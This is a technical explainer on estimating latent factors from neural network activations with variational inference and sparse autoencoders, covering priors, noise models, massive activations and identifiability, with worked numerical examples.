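# Recovering latent factors from neural network activations with variational and amortised inference

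## What activations are and how variational inference works

Recovering latent factors from a neural network means estimating the hidden variables that produced its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes an input. A language model partway through a sentence may encode in one list of a few thousand numbers that the text is French, that it concerns tax law and that a quotation has just opened, and each fact need not have its own number. Researchers in interpretability (the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs) therefore write down a statistical model in which unobserved factors generate the list, and estimate the factors from a large sample of such lists. Many of their tools come from variational inference, a branch of statistics that replaces an intractable sum over possible explanations with an optimisation problem. The tool they use most, the sparse autoencoder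 (SAE), came instead from sparse coding, an older method with roots in neuroscience, but it serves a similar purpose in estimating hidden factors from data.

### Activations and directions

An activation is the vector of numbers that a network computes at one layer for one input position. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each position corresponds to a token, which is a word or part of a word. The model keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and passes it through a series of blocks. Each block contains attention layers, which move information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons, which process each token separately. Both add their results to the residual stream. Most work on latent factors uses activations from the residual stream. In Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models in *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), each of these activations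 has 4,096 coordinates.

A single coordinate of the residual stream has no special meaning. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, give the reason for vectors of this kind: one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear map to the whole space, undo it in the weights that read from the space, and have an identical model with entirely different coordinates. So researchers look for directions instead. Under the linear representation hypothesis, each factor has a direction dᵢ in activation space and a strength zᵢ on the current input, and the activation is roughly the weighted sum

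x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The familiar evidence for the hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Under the hypothesis, only the step from the factors' values to the activation is linear. A factor's value, such as whether a text is in French, can still be a complicated function of the words.

A latent factor is an unobserved variable that, under the model's assumptions, helped produce the activation. A latent is one coordinate of the code that a fitted method outputs, and it may or may not match a factor. Much of the literature uses "feature" for both, but *Gemma Scope* (2024), which documents a public collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reserves "latent" for what the autoencoder computes.

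### Superposition

A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can hold vastly more that are almost perpendicular, since their number can grow exponentially with the dimension. A network can therefore represent more factors than it has dimensions, provided that some overlap between their directions is acceptable. This arrangement, called superposition, causes interference, because a readout along one direction also includes a share of every active factor that overlaps with it. If each factor is absent on most inputs, overlapping factors are rarely active together and the interference stays small.

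Elhage and colleagues deliberately produced the effect by training tiny networks to represent five factors in two dimensions. When the factors were nearly always active, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When factors were absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five in a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this would carry over to real networks.

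A smaller case shows how interference affects recovery. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers two on-off factors, each active with probability p, stored in one dimension as x = z₁ − z₂. A positive x means that only the first factor is on, and a negative x means that only the second is. When both are on, they cancel and x is zero, the same as when neither is on. Both are on with probability p², so a decoder that assigns positive values to the first factor and negative values to the second accounts for 1 − p/(1 − p) of each factor's variance, or about 95% when p is 0.05. The best linear readout accounts for half, however rare the factors are. A poor linear readout is therefore weak evidence that a factor is absent.

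### A model with two factors and one activation

A generative model has two parts: a prior p(z), which gives the probability of each setting of the latents before we observe the activation, and a likelihood p(x|z), which gives the distribution of activations for a given setting. As a toy example, consider an activation with two coordinates and two latent factors. Factor one adds the vector (1, 0) when it is on, and factor two adds (0.6, 0.8), so the cosine similarity between their directions is 0.6. Each factor is on with probability 0.1, independently of the other. Each coordinate also has added Gaussian noise with variance 0.1. The observed activation is (0.9, 0.3).

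What produced it? There are four possible explanations, and Bayes' rule weighs each by its prior probability times how well it fits:

p(z|x) = p(x|z) p(z) / p(x).

The left-hand side is the posterior, the distribution over latents given this one activation.

| Factors on | Noise-free activation | Squared error | Prior | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | (0, 0) | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.112 |
| One only | (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.680 |
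| Two only | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.205 |
| Both | (1.6, 0.8) | 0.74 | 0.01 | 0.003 |

Factor one is probably responsible for the activation, but there is about a 21% chance that factor two is on. If we learned that factor one was on, that probability would fall below 0.5%, because factor one would already account for the activation. Statisticians call this explaining away. *Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses the textbook example of wet grass, which could mean rain or a sprinkler. If the roof is also wet, rain becomes more likely and the sprinkler less likely.

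The denominator p(x) is the probability density that the model gives to the activation, summed over all four explanations. It is called the evidence or marginal likelihood, and its logarithm, the log-likelihood, is −2.06 here. To learn the directions from data instead of assuming them, we would like to choose the directions that maximise the average log-likelihood.

The sum has four terms with two on-off latents and 2ᵐ terms with m of them. The autoencoder for Llama 3.1 8B in *At the Edge of Understanding* has 65,536 latents, so there are about 47 trillion ways to switch on exactly three. If the latents have graded strengths, every term also becomes an integral. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) points out that computing the posterior and computing the evidence are the same difficulty. The joint probability p(x, z) = p(x|z) p(z) is easy to compute for any particular z,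 so either quantity would give the other by division, but for large models neither is available.

### The evidence lower bound

Variational inference gets around the missing evidence by proposing a simpler distribution q(z) and adjusting it until it is close to the posterior. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average under q of the log-ratio between the two distributions:

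KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)) = E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|x)].

It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise. It still contains the unknown posterior, but a few lines of algebra remove it. For every z, p(x) equals p(x, z) divided by p(z|x). Take logarithms, average over q, then add and subtract log q(z):

log p(x) = E_q[log p(x, z) − log p(z|x)]

= E_q[log p(x, z) − log q(z)] + E_q[log q(z) − log p(z|x)]

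= ELBO(q) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z|x)).

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) can be computed because it involves only the joint probability and q. The log-likelihood equals the ELBO plus the divergence, which cannot be negative, so the ELBO never exceeds the log-likelihood. The log-likelihood does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the ELBO lowers the divergence by the same amount. The ELBO can also be the objective for learning the directions, but the remaining gap, which comes partly from restricting q and partly from sharing an encoder, can affect what the model learns.

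Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe (2016), in *Variational Inference*, rewrite the bound in a form that is easier to read:

ELBO(q) = E_q[log p(x|z)] − KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)).

One term of the objective is high when the proposed latents reproduce the activation, and the other penalises departures from the prior. If the prior favours mostly-zero codes, the objective balances reconstruction against sparsity.

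### Mean-field families

The optimisation searches over a set of candidates for q, called the variational family. The usual choice is the mean-field family, which gives each latent its own distribution and multiplies these together: q(z) = q₁(z₁) q₂(z₂) … qₘ(zₘ). Each of these distributions can take any form, but q cannot represent correlations between latents because it treats them as independent.

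In the two-factor example a mean-field q consists of two numbers, the probability q₁ that factor one is on and the probability q₂ that factor two is on. Coordinate ascent, the standard algorithm in the review by Blei and colleagues, updates each in turn while holding the other fixed. Here the updates come out as

log-odds of factor one = 1.8 − 6q₂

log-odds of factor two = 0.6 − 6q₁.

The 6 is the overlap between the directions (0.6) divided by the noise variance (0.1). It produces explaining away, in which a rise in one probability lowers the other. After a few rounds the values settle at q₁ = 0.85 and q₂ = 0.01, while the exact posterior probabilities were 0.68 and 0.21. The ELBO at this point is −2.28 and the log-likelihood is −2.06. The difference of 0.22 is the KL divergence.

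The best mean-field approximation is therefore overconfident and gives almost no probability to the rival explanation. Under the posterior, probably one explanation or the other holds, but hardly ever both, and no product of independent distributions can represent that dependence. Blei and colleagues attribute the general tendency towards overconfidence to the direction of the divergence, which heavily penalises putting probability where the posterior has little but only lightly penalises leaving out places where the posterior has some. In their example, the mean-field approximation to a strongly correlated two-dimensional Gaussian has the right centre, but no correlation and variances that are too small. We should expect the same overconfidence in activation space, where overlapping directions are unavoidable. Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws samples from the posterior, has no such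 bias in the limit of long runs, but it is usually too slow for data on this scale.

### Sampling and amortisation

Few models have updates as simple as those two lines. The general method is gradient ascent on the ELBO, which is difficult because the bound contains an average over samples from q, and changing q's parameters changes the samples. *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* (Kingma and Welling, 2013) addresses this with the reparameterisation trick. To sample z from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation s, one draws noise ε from a fixed standard Gaussian and sets z = μ + sε. The sample is then a smooth function of μ and s, so backpropagation gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient. The review *Amortized Variational Inference* (2022) notes that the trick does not extend directly to discrete latents, which require a further approximation. This limitation matters for activations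 because whether a factor is present is a discrete question.

Coordinate ascent found q₁ and q₂ for one activation, and it would have to be run again for the next, because classical variational inference fits separate parameters for every data point. The Gemma Scope autoencoders that Vafaii and colleagues use for comparison saw 8 billion tokens in training, and a separate optimisation for each would take a great deal of computation. Amortised inference instead trains a single encoder network that maps any activation to the parameters of q. Training takes a lot of computation, but it is done once, and each activation then needs only a single forward pass. The best-known example is the variational autoencoder (VAE), which trains the encoder by gradient ascent on the ELBO, together with a decoder that supplies the likelihood. Because the encoder uses the same weights for every activation, its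 q for a particular activation may be worse than the one a dedicated optimisation would have found.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder also has an encoder and a decoder, in simpler forms. In the notation used so far, with g for a nonlinear function, it computes

z = g(W x + b) and x̂ = D z + c.

The encoder multiplies the activation by a matrix W, adds a bias b and applies g, which sets most entries to zero. The linear decoder sums the columns of the dictionary D, each weighted by its latent, and adds a constant c. These columns, or atoms, are the directions the method learned. The code is much wider than the activation. The one for Llama 3.1 8B has sixteen latents per activation coordinate. Training minimises the squared reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖², usually with a penalty λS(z) that grows as the code becomes less sparse.

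The variants differ mainly in how they obtain the zeros. The early design uses a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty, the sum of the latents' magnitudes. The penalty makes the fitted latents too small, even when the atoms are exactly right. For example, if one atom of unit length is active with true strength a, minimising (a − z)² + λz gives z = a − λ/2. Training normally holds the atoms at unit length, because otherwise it could make the penalty arbitrarily small by shrinking the latents and lengthening the atoms to match.

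Top-K autoencoders drop the sparsity penalty and instead keep the K largest entries for each activation, setting the rest to zero. BatchTopK applies the limit across a batch, so some activations can use more latents than others. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) proposed the JumpReLU, which gives each latent its own threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. They argue that a threshold handles interference better than a ReLU. When a factor is absent, overlap with other factors often leaves the encoder's raw value slightly positive. A ReLU lets these false positives through, and lowering the bias to suppress them also makes every genuine value too small. A threshold can suppress them without changing the values above it.

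JumpReLU training directly penalises the number of non-zero latents (the L0 penalty). A small change in a threshold usually leaves this count unchanged, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, and the method substitutes an approximate gradient in a narrow window around each threshold. On activations from Gemma 2 9B, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that at equal sparsity JumpReLU autoencoders reconstructed better than Gated ones (an earlier design that also separates selection from strength) and at least as well as Top-K. Human and automated raters, however, found randomly chosen latents from all three about equally interpretable.

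A sparse autoencoder (SAE) performs amortised inference, even though it isn't defined in terms of a posterior. For a fixed dictionary D, the best code z for a single activation x is the one that minimises ‖x − Dz − c‖² + λS(z). This is the sparse coding problem. Algorithms such as FISTA solve it by repeatedly correcting and shrinking the code, starting afresh for each activation. The autoencoder instead approximates the best code with one matrix multiplication and one nonlinearity, using weights trained to give good codes on average across the data. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the SAE as a sparse coding problem with the added constraint that one shared encoder must produce every code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024)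 likewise describes the SAE as giving up some precision in order to use much less computation.

The one real difference from a variational autoencoder is that the SAE's encoder returns a single code instead of a distribution. This code in effect approximates the most probable explanation under a prior that favours sparse codes. For the activation (0.9, 0.3), that explanation is "factor one only", and the output does not include the one-in-five chance that factor two was responsible.

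### Latents and the factors a network uses

The training objective of a sparse autoencoder, variational or not, compares x with x̂ and penalises complexity, but does not measure how the network later uses its activations. A dictionary could therefore score well with directions that later layers ignore. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, gives the example of sentiment: a latent may predict whether a text is positive, and editing it may even make the model's output more positive, yet it may not be the variable the model itself uses to judge sentiment. Shi and colleagues distinguish six levels of claim about a factor, ranging from the claim that the activation contains some information about it to an account in terms of factors that correctly predicts the results of interventions it was not fitted to.

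The latent factors, or features, that these methods try to recover are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues considered defining a feature as any function of the input, as any property that people can understand, or as any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably represent with a dedicated neuron. They used the last definition but acknowledged that it was slightly circular. It is therefore unclear what would make the latents that a method returns the features that the network uses.

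## Writing down the generative model that a method assumes

A method for recovering factors makes assumptions about how often factors occur, how strong they are and how they combine, and different assumptions can give different factors from the same activations. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) puts such methods into a common form, in which a distribution over concepts is the prior, a "mixing kernel" is the likelihood, and the concept extractor is the resulting posterior. Papers on sparse autoencoders often state neither a prior nor a likelihood, but the training loss implies both.

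### From the loss to a posterior

Suppose that an activation is a weighted sum of atoms plus noise, x = Dz + c + ε, and that the noise is Gaussian with variance σ² in every coordinate. Give each latent an independent Laplace prior, which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that fall off exponentially:

p(zⱼ) = exp(−|zⱼ|/τ) / (2τ).

The scale τ is the average magnitude of the latent. By Bayes' rule, the negative logarithm of the posterior is

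−log p(z|x) = ‖x − Dz − c‖²/(2σ²) + Σⱼ|zⱼ|/τ + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² and dropping the constant does not move the minimum, and gives

‖x − Dz − c‖² + λ Σⱼ|zⱼ|, with λ = 2σ²/τ.

This is the sparse coding loss with an L1 penalty. The code that minimises it is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate, the most probable explanation of the activation. Mencattini and colleagues use the same derivation for sparsity penalties in general, where the implied prior is the exponential of minus the weighted penalty. Since an SAE amortises sparse coding, it amortises MAP estimation. If the encoder ends in a ReLU, the latents cannot be negative, and the prior is the exponential distribution, which is the positive half of the Laplace distribution.

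The earlier example had directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), noise variance 0.1 and the activation (0.9, 0.3). Let the two factors now have graded, non-negative strengths that average 1, so that λ is 0.2. Setting the derivatives of the loss to zero gives

z₁ + 0.6z₂ = 0.9 − 0.1

0.6z₁ + z₂ = 0.78 − 0.1,

where 0.9 and 0.78 are the dot products of the activation with the two directions, and the 0.1 on the right is λ/2. The solution is z₁ = 0.61 and z₂ = 0.31. Under the on-off prior of the earlier example, the most probable explanation was factor one alone. With an exponential prior, the most probable explanation includes both factors.

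### Why the loss is not a bound on the likelihood

The evidence lower bound (ELBO) includes the entropy of q, −E_q[log q(z)], which measures how spread out q is. A MAP estimate corresponds to a q that puts all its probability on one code, which is the limit of a Gaussian centred on that code as its width s shrinks to zero. The Gaussian's entropy contains a log s term for each latent, so in this limit the entropy and the ELBO both fall to minus infinity. The SAE's loss is finite because it omits the entropy, but the remaining term, the joint density p(x, z) at one code, does not bound the log-likelihood.

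If we measure each latent in units a thousand times larger, the distribution of activations stays the same, but the density p(x, z) rises by a factor of a thousand per latent. With enough latents, log p(x, z) exceeds log p(x). We therefore can't use an SAE's loss to judge which of two priors, or which of two dictionary widths, makes the data more probable.

The problem does not arise for on-off latents, because a point mass on a discrete code has zero entropy. In the earlier example, putting all the probability on "factor one only" gives a valid bound of −2.44, which is looser than the mean-field approximation's −2.28.

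In *Learning Sparse Codes with Entropy-Based ELBOs*, Velychko, Fischer and colleagues (2023) point out that MAP training needs atoms of fixed length and cannot learn the noise variance and the sparsity separately, because only their combination λ appears in the loss. λ must also be set outside training, since the loss is always lowest when λ is zero. They instead use a Gaussian q with non-zero width and derive the best values of the prior scales and the noise variance. The best prior scale for a latent is its average magnitude under q. The best noise variance is the average squared error per coordinate when codes are drawn from q, so it includes the error due to uncertainty about the latents.

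### Priors on a single latent

The choice of prior changes the inferred factors even when the directions are known exactly. The table shows the results for the activation (0.9, 0.3) under five priors, with the same directions and noise.

| Prior on each latent | Penalty on an active latent | Result for factors one and two |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal | Half the squared strength | Strengths 0.61 and 0.37 |
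| Exponential, mean 1 | Proportional to strength | Strengths 0.61 and 0.31 |
| Fixed cost (L0) | Constant | Strengths 0.90 and 0 |
| Bernoulli, on with probability 0.1 | Constant | On and off |
| Spike-and-slab, on with probability 0.1 | Constant, plus half the squared strength | One only 45%, neither 34%, two only 18%, both 3% |

Variational autoencoders usually use a standard normal prior, mainly because its KL term has a simple formula. For a Gaussian q with mean μ and standard deviation s, each latent contributes ½(s² + μ² − 1 − log s²). This prior does not favour sparsity, so it poorly describes factors that are absent from most inputs. It also has side effects in training, discussed later.

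The Laplace prior makes inference easier. Velychko and colleagues note that its posterior has a single peak, so an algorithm that climbs steadily will not get stuck on a lower one. But the zeros in a sparse code come from taking the posterior's maximum, and the prior almost never produces them. Practically every code drawn from a Laplace prior over 65,536 latents would have all of them active. As a description of how activations arise, the prior therefore contradicts the assumption that each input involves few factors.

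The L0 penalty does not depend on an active latent's strength, so it avoids the shrinkage that L1 causes. In the table, it selects factor one alone for any penalty weight between 0.09 and 0.81, on the scale of the squared error, and both factors below 0.09. *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?* (2025) shows more generally that as the weight on the L0 penalty shrinks towards zero, the problem becomes reconstructing exactly with as few latents as possible. Top-K also limits the number of active latents without penalising their strengths. Neither L0 nor Top-K implies a proper prior, because a distribution that is flat over all strengths cannot sum to one.

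The spike-and-slab prior comes closest to the usual picture of a factor that is normally absent and has a variable strength when present. Each latent is exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ (the spike), and otherwise comes from a continuous distribution, usually a Gaussian (the slab). In the table its verdict is less decisive than the Bernoulli prior's, because the slab spreads its probability over many strengths, most of which fit the activation badly. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, use a q of the same form, in which ω is the probability that the latent is active. The KL term for one latent is then

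ω · ½(s² + μ² − 1 − log s²) + ω log(ω/ρ) + (1 − ω) log((1 − ω)/(1 − ρ)).

The first part is the standard normal formula, weighted by the probability that the latent is active, and the rest is a penalty for departing from the prior activation rate. The drawbacks of this realism are that someone has to choose or learn ρ and that gradients do not pass through the on-off switch. Solomon and colleagues tested the method on problems such as filling in missing parts of images and computed tomography, so their results are not evidence about network activations.

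A Bernoulli prior without a slab is simpler and suits factors that are either present or absent, but it cannot represent how strongly a factor is present. Mixture priors, covered later, model activation space differently, by assigning each activation to one of several clusters.

### Priors that link latents

All the priors in the table assume independent latents, but real features are rarely independent. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark that generates artificial activations from known factors, can therefore make some factors tend to occur together and arrange factors in hierarchies, such as "golden retriever" under "dog". Earlier work had found that SAEs handle both kinds of dependence badly.

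Dependence between factors can matter a lot, even when their directions and individual frequencies stay the same. In the earlier example with two on-off factors, each was on with probability 0.1. If they usually occur together, with both on 8% of the time and each on alone 2% of the time, then for the same activation the probability that both are on rises from 0.3% to 7%. The probability that neither is on rises from 11% to 36%, and the probability that only factor one is on falls from 68% to 44%.

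A structured prior builds in such dependence. With a Gaussian prior, the simplest way is to learn a full covariance matrix instead of fixing it to the identity. Other versions allow correlations only within blocks of related latents, or use a graph to specify which latents should have similar values. Toy experiments offer only weak support so far. In one with 32 latents and correlated factors, a variational autoencoder reached a mean squared error of 0.025, compared with 0.032 for an L1 autoencoder. But the variational model also kept more latents active, an average of 15 compared with 12, and a lower reconstruction error does not show that either model recovered the right factors. A full covariance matrix is also impractical for a real dictionary, because with 65,536 latents it would have over two billion distinct entries.

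### Priors that link positions

An SAE's loss is a sum over token positions, so the corresponding probability is a product over positions, and the implied prior makes the code at each token independent of the codes at all other tokens. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager et al., 2025) derives this for ReLU, Top-K, BatchTopK and JumpReLU autoencoders and tests the assumption on two language models. Up to 80% of the variance of an activation lay in the space spanned by the activations at the preceding 500 tokens. The number of dimensions the activations occupied also grew steadily with position in the text, whereas the prior implies the same expected number of active latents at every position.

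Lubana and colleagues also proved that if activations lie on a smooth surface with at least as many dimensions as the code has active latents, an accurate SAE must switch between sets of latents somewhere in the neighbourhood of any point. The SAE can therefore explain nearby activations with different latents. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, uses attention to predict part of each activation from earlier ones, and assumes independence over time only for the remainder.

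The estimated codes can be dependent even when the prior treats them as independent. Activations at neighbouring tokens share information because attention moves it between them, and similar activations often get similar codes. The prior matters most in ambiguous cases like (0.9, 0.3), where a neighbour's code could help decide between explanations but the loss gives it no weight.

Mencattini and colleagues made the corresponding argument for images in October 2026. A vision transformer divides an image into square patches and computes an activation for each. Shuffling the patches together with their codes leaves an SAE's loss unchanged, so the loss cannot favour a latent that covers a whole object over one that covers scattered pieces of it. They argue that this contributes to fragmentation, in which several latents share one concept and a latent's activation map has holes inside the object.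 In activations from DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, a patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

They replaced the independent prior with one that divides each patch's code zᵢ into a smooth part sᵢ, which neighbours share, and a local part rᵢ for details such as edges and small objects. Besides an L1 penalty on each part, the loss has the term

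(γ/2) [Σ wᵢⱼ‖sᵢ − sⱼ‖² + κ Σ‖rᵢ‖² − Σ wᵢⱼ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²],

where γ sets the strength of the spatial prior, wᵢⱼ is the weight of the link between patches i and j, and the sums with wᵢⱼ run over neighbouring pairs. The first sum penalises differences between smooth codes. The last rewards differences between local codes, and κ is just large enough to stop that reward from growing without limit. The encoder, called Spatial-SAE, estimates the smooth part of a patch from its neighbours alone, using attention. A second encoder then explains what the smooth part leaves over.

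The synthetic test used 16 × 16 grids of activations with known factors and 300 matched pairs of runs for each type of SAE. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which Spatial-SAE beat the standard version. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) measures how closely the learned factors match the true ones, and F1 measures how well a method identifies which factors are active.

| Type of SAE | MCC | F1 | Reconstruction |
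|---|---|---|---|
| Top-K | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

These results could reflect the two-part encoder instead of the prior, so Mencattini and colleagues also compared it with an identical encoder trained with γ set to zero. The spatial term raised F1 in every setting, by up to 6.9 percentage points. They did not sample the data from their own prior, which would have made the test too easy. But the generator did combine smooth and local components, so the test still favoured a method designed to find both.

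On DINOv2 activations, where nobody knows the true factors, they measured how well the best latent for each labelled class matched the class's location in the image, relative to a supervised linear probe. For Top-K, this score rose from 57.5 to 65.4. A measure of whether codes agree within a labelled region rose from 15.5 to 25.9, although the new penalty directly encourages something close to this agreement. Reconstruction got worse, mostly in fine spatial detail, with a gap in explained variance of 0.11 for the smoothest patterns and 0.37 for the finest. Whether the trade is good depends on whether the fine detail includes factors of interest, and a prior designed around image regions already builds in an assumption about that.

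### The noise model

The likelihood is also a modelling choice. Squared error corresponds to isotropic noise, which has the same variance in every direction, so it penalises errors of the same size equally. Suppose instead that the first coordinate in the on-off example has noise variance 1 and the second still has 0.1. Noise alone could then easily produce a value of 0.9 in the first coordinate, so the probability that neither factor is on rises from 11% to 80%, and the probability that only factor one is on falls from 68% to 13%.

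Rescaling activations before measuring the error has the same effect as changing the noise model. Dividing a coordinate by its standard deviation amounts to assuming noise proportional to that standard deviation. Whitening rotates and rescales the activations so that all directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Measuring the error in whitened coordinates therefore amounts to assuming noise with covariance proportional to that of the data. Training then rewards modelling low-variance directions as much as high-variance ones, whether they contain factors or noise.

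Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, tried a variant on Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B. Their encoder and sparsity penalty use whitened activations, but they restore the original scale before computing the error. The noise model therefore stays isotropic in the original units, while whitening affects the codes and the sparsity penalty. For ReLU autoencoders, accuracy in predicting a label from a single latent rose from 75.7% to 81.2%, and a score for removing spurious correlations rose from 0.176 to 0.271, but explained variance fell from 81.3% to 77.2%. Top-K autoencoders gained about as much in prediction but did not change significantly on the two disentanglement tests. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening may cause the model to use some of its capacity on noisy directions.

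### Massive activations

The noise model matters most when a few coordinates are enormous. Transformers produce such values, called massive activations, in a few coordinates and at certain tokens, and they cause other tokens to attend to those tokens. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction. With isotropic noise, reconstructing that direction is nearly all that counts. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE reconstructs it almost perfectly, then

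unexplained share of all variance ≈ (1 − w) × unexplained share of the rest.

Their SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained.

The prior then determines how the SAE represents the large direction. Take an activation of (10, 0). The atom (1, 0) with strength 10 reconstructs it exactly, but so do the atoms (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87), each with strength 10, because their second coordinates cancel. Top-K assigns both solutions the same loss whenever K is at least two, and in three or more dimensions there are infinitely many such pairs. An L1 penalty favours the single atom, because its strength is 10 while the pair's strengths add up to 20. Delisle and Tan prove that, for atoms of unit length, the sum of the strengths is smallest when every active atom points along the activation.

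They saw the ambiguity in practice by training SAEs on the same data from different random starting points. In GPT-2, they ranked Top-K latents by how much the model's predictions worsened without them. Of the top 50, an average of 47 had no counterpart in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. Removing one of these latents is damaging because it breaks the cancellation. In the example, removing the second atom changes the reconstruction from (10, 0) to (5, 8.7). Adding an L1 penalty to Top-K raised the share of the top 50 with a counterpart from 6.4% to 94.9%, while sparsity and reconstruction changed by less than 1%.

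With the penalty, the number of latents partly aligned with the dominant direction rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run, whereas the proof would suggest a single aligned atom. These latents still made up 73% of the top 50. The runs came to agree on a complicated decomposition, but their agreement does not show that it is the right one.

Delisle and Tan's own remedy is to subtract the dominant direction, train the SAE on what remains, and add the direction back to the output. In the generative model, this gives the direction its own latent with no sparsity penalty, so the sparse prior applies only to the rest. In the affected models, the share of the top 50 with a counterpart rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. The error outside the dominant direction fell by 0.8% to 33.9% in every model they tested. In a separate comparison on Qwen 2.5 7B, whitening reduced this error slightly more than subtraction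 did (39.4% against 37.6%), but it raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. The higher total error could matter if the reconstruction replaces the original activation, because the network uses the dominant direction to steer attention.

Normalising each activation is another option, and it changes the reported scores as well as the training. In the original coordinates, the unexplained share outside the dominant direction was 10.9 times the total unexplained share for one of OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. In the normalised coordinates that the SAE was built for, it was only 1.03 times the total. Leaving out the first token of each text is even simpler. This reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3% in Llama 3.1 8B, but in Qwen 2.5 7B the share was still 99.7%.

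## Checking whether the data determine the factors

Even exact inference cannot recover factors that the data do not determine. Suppose two models with different dictionaries give every activation the same probability. No sample, however large, can distinguish them, so exact inference will still return arbitrary factors. A model is identifiable if the data and its assumptions rule out such alternatives, apart from trivial changes to the order, sign and scale of the factors. Identifiability depends on the prior and the likelihood, so one can often determine it mathematically before fitting the model.

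### Rotations of Gaussian latents

Factor analysis is the standard example of a model that is not identifiable. Its latents come from a standard normal distribution, and the activation is x = Dz plus noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. These activations are Gaussian, so their mean and covariance describe them completely, and the covariance is DDᵀ + σ²I. Now replace D by DQ, where Q is any rotation, so that QQᵀ = I. The covariance stays the same, because

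(DQ)(DQ)ᵀ = DQQᵀDᵀ = DDᵀ.

Rotating the latent space by 45 degrees turns the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) from the earlier example into (1.13, 0.57) and (−0.28, 0.57), and both pairs imply the same covariance. For the activation (0.9, 0.3), exact inference gives strengths of 0.61 and 0.37 with the original pair and 0.70 and −0.17 with the rotated pair. Both pairs of strengths reconstruct the activation as (0.84, 0.30). With 50 Gaussian latents in a space of 4,096 dimensions, we could learn which 50-dimensional subspace the directions span and how the variance is distributed within it, but not the directions themselves.

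Squires and Ravikumar describe the classical remedy, a theorem Pierre Comon proved in 1994. If the factors are independent and at most one is Gaussian, the data determine their directions. Rotating independent non-Gaussian factors leaves them uncorrelated but makes them dependent, and this dependence is detectable in the data. For instance, with two on-off factors and no noise, the activations lie at the corners of a parallelogram whose sides are parallel to the two directions. However, the theorem requires at least as many dimensions as factors, so it does not cover superposition.

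Squires and Ravikumar also give a test for a broad class of models. It compares the transformations of the latents that lead to another permitted prior with those that a permitted decoder can undo. If only trivial transformations are in both sets, the model is identifiable. Factor analysis fails the test because every rotation is in both sets.

### Nonlinear decoders

If the decoder is nonlinear, as in most variational autoencoders, independent non-Gaussian latents are no longer enough to determine the factors. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello et al., 2019) proves this for any prior with independent continuous latents. One can reshape each latent separately into a Gaussian, rotate the result, and reverse the reshaping. The new latents have the same joint distribution as the originals, but each combines several of them.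 A flexible decoder can undo the mixing, so both sets can produce the same distribution of data.

Later work restored identifiability by adding assumptions. Khemakhem and colleagues (2020) use an extra observed variable, such as a class label or a time index. The latents must be independent given this variable, and their distributions must vary enough with it. Kivva and colleagues (2022) drop the extra variable and assume a Gaussian mixture prior and a piecewise-affine decoder, such as a ReLU network. Under mild conditions, the data then determine the latents up to an affine map (a linear map plus a shift). Affine maps include rotations, so recovering individual directions requires further assumptions. Most work on activations keeps the decoder linear and relies on sparsity instead.

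### Unique codes for a known dictionary

Even if we know the dictionary D, the code for an activation may be ambiguous. A dictionary with more atoms than dimensions has infinitely many exact codes for any activation it can reconstruct. Suppose we allow only codes with at most k non-zero entries, and two different codes, z and z′, give the same activation. Then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of at most 2k atoms is linearly dependent. The spark of a dictionary is the size of its smallest linearly dependent set of atoms. If the spark is greater than 2k, no two codes with at most k non-zero entries can give the same activation.

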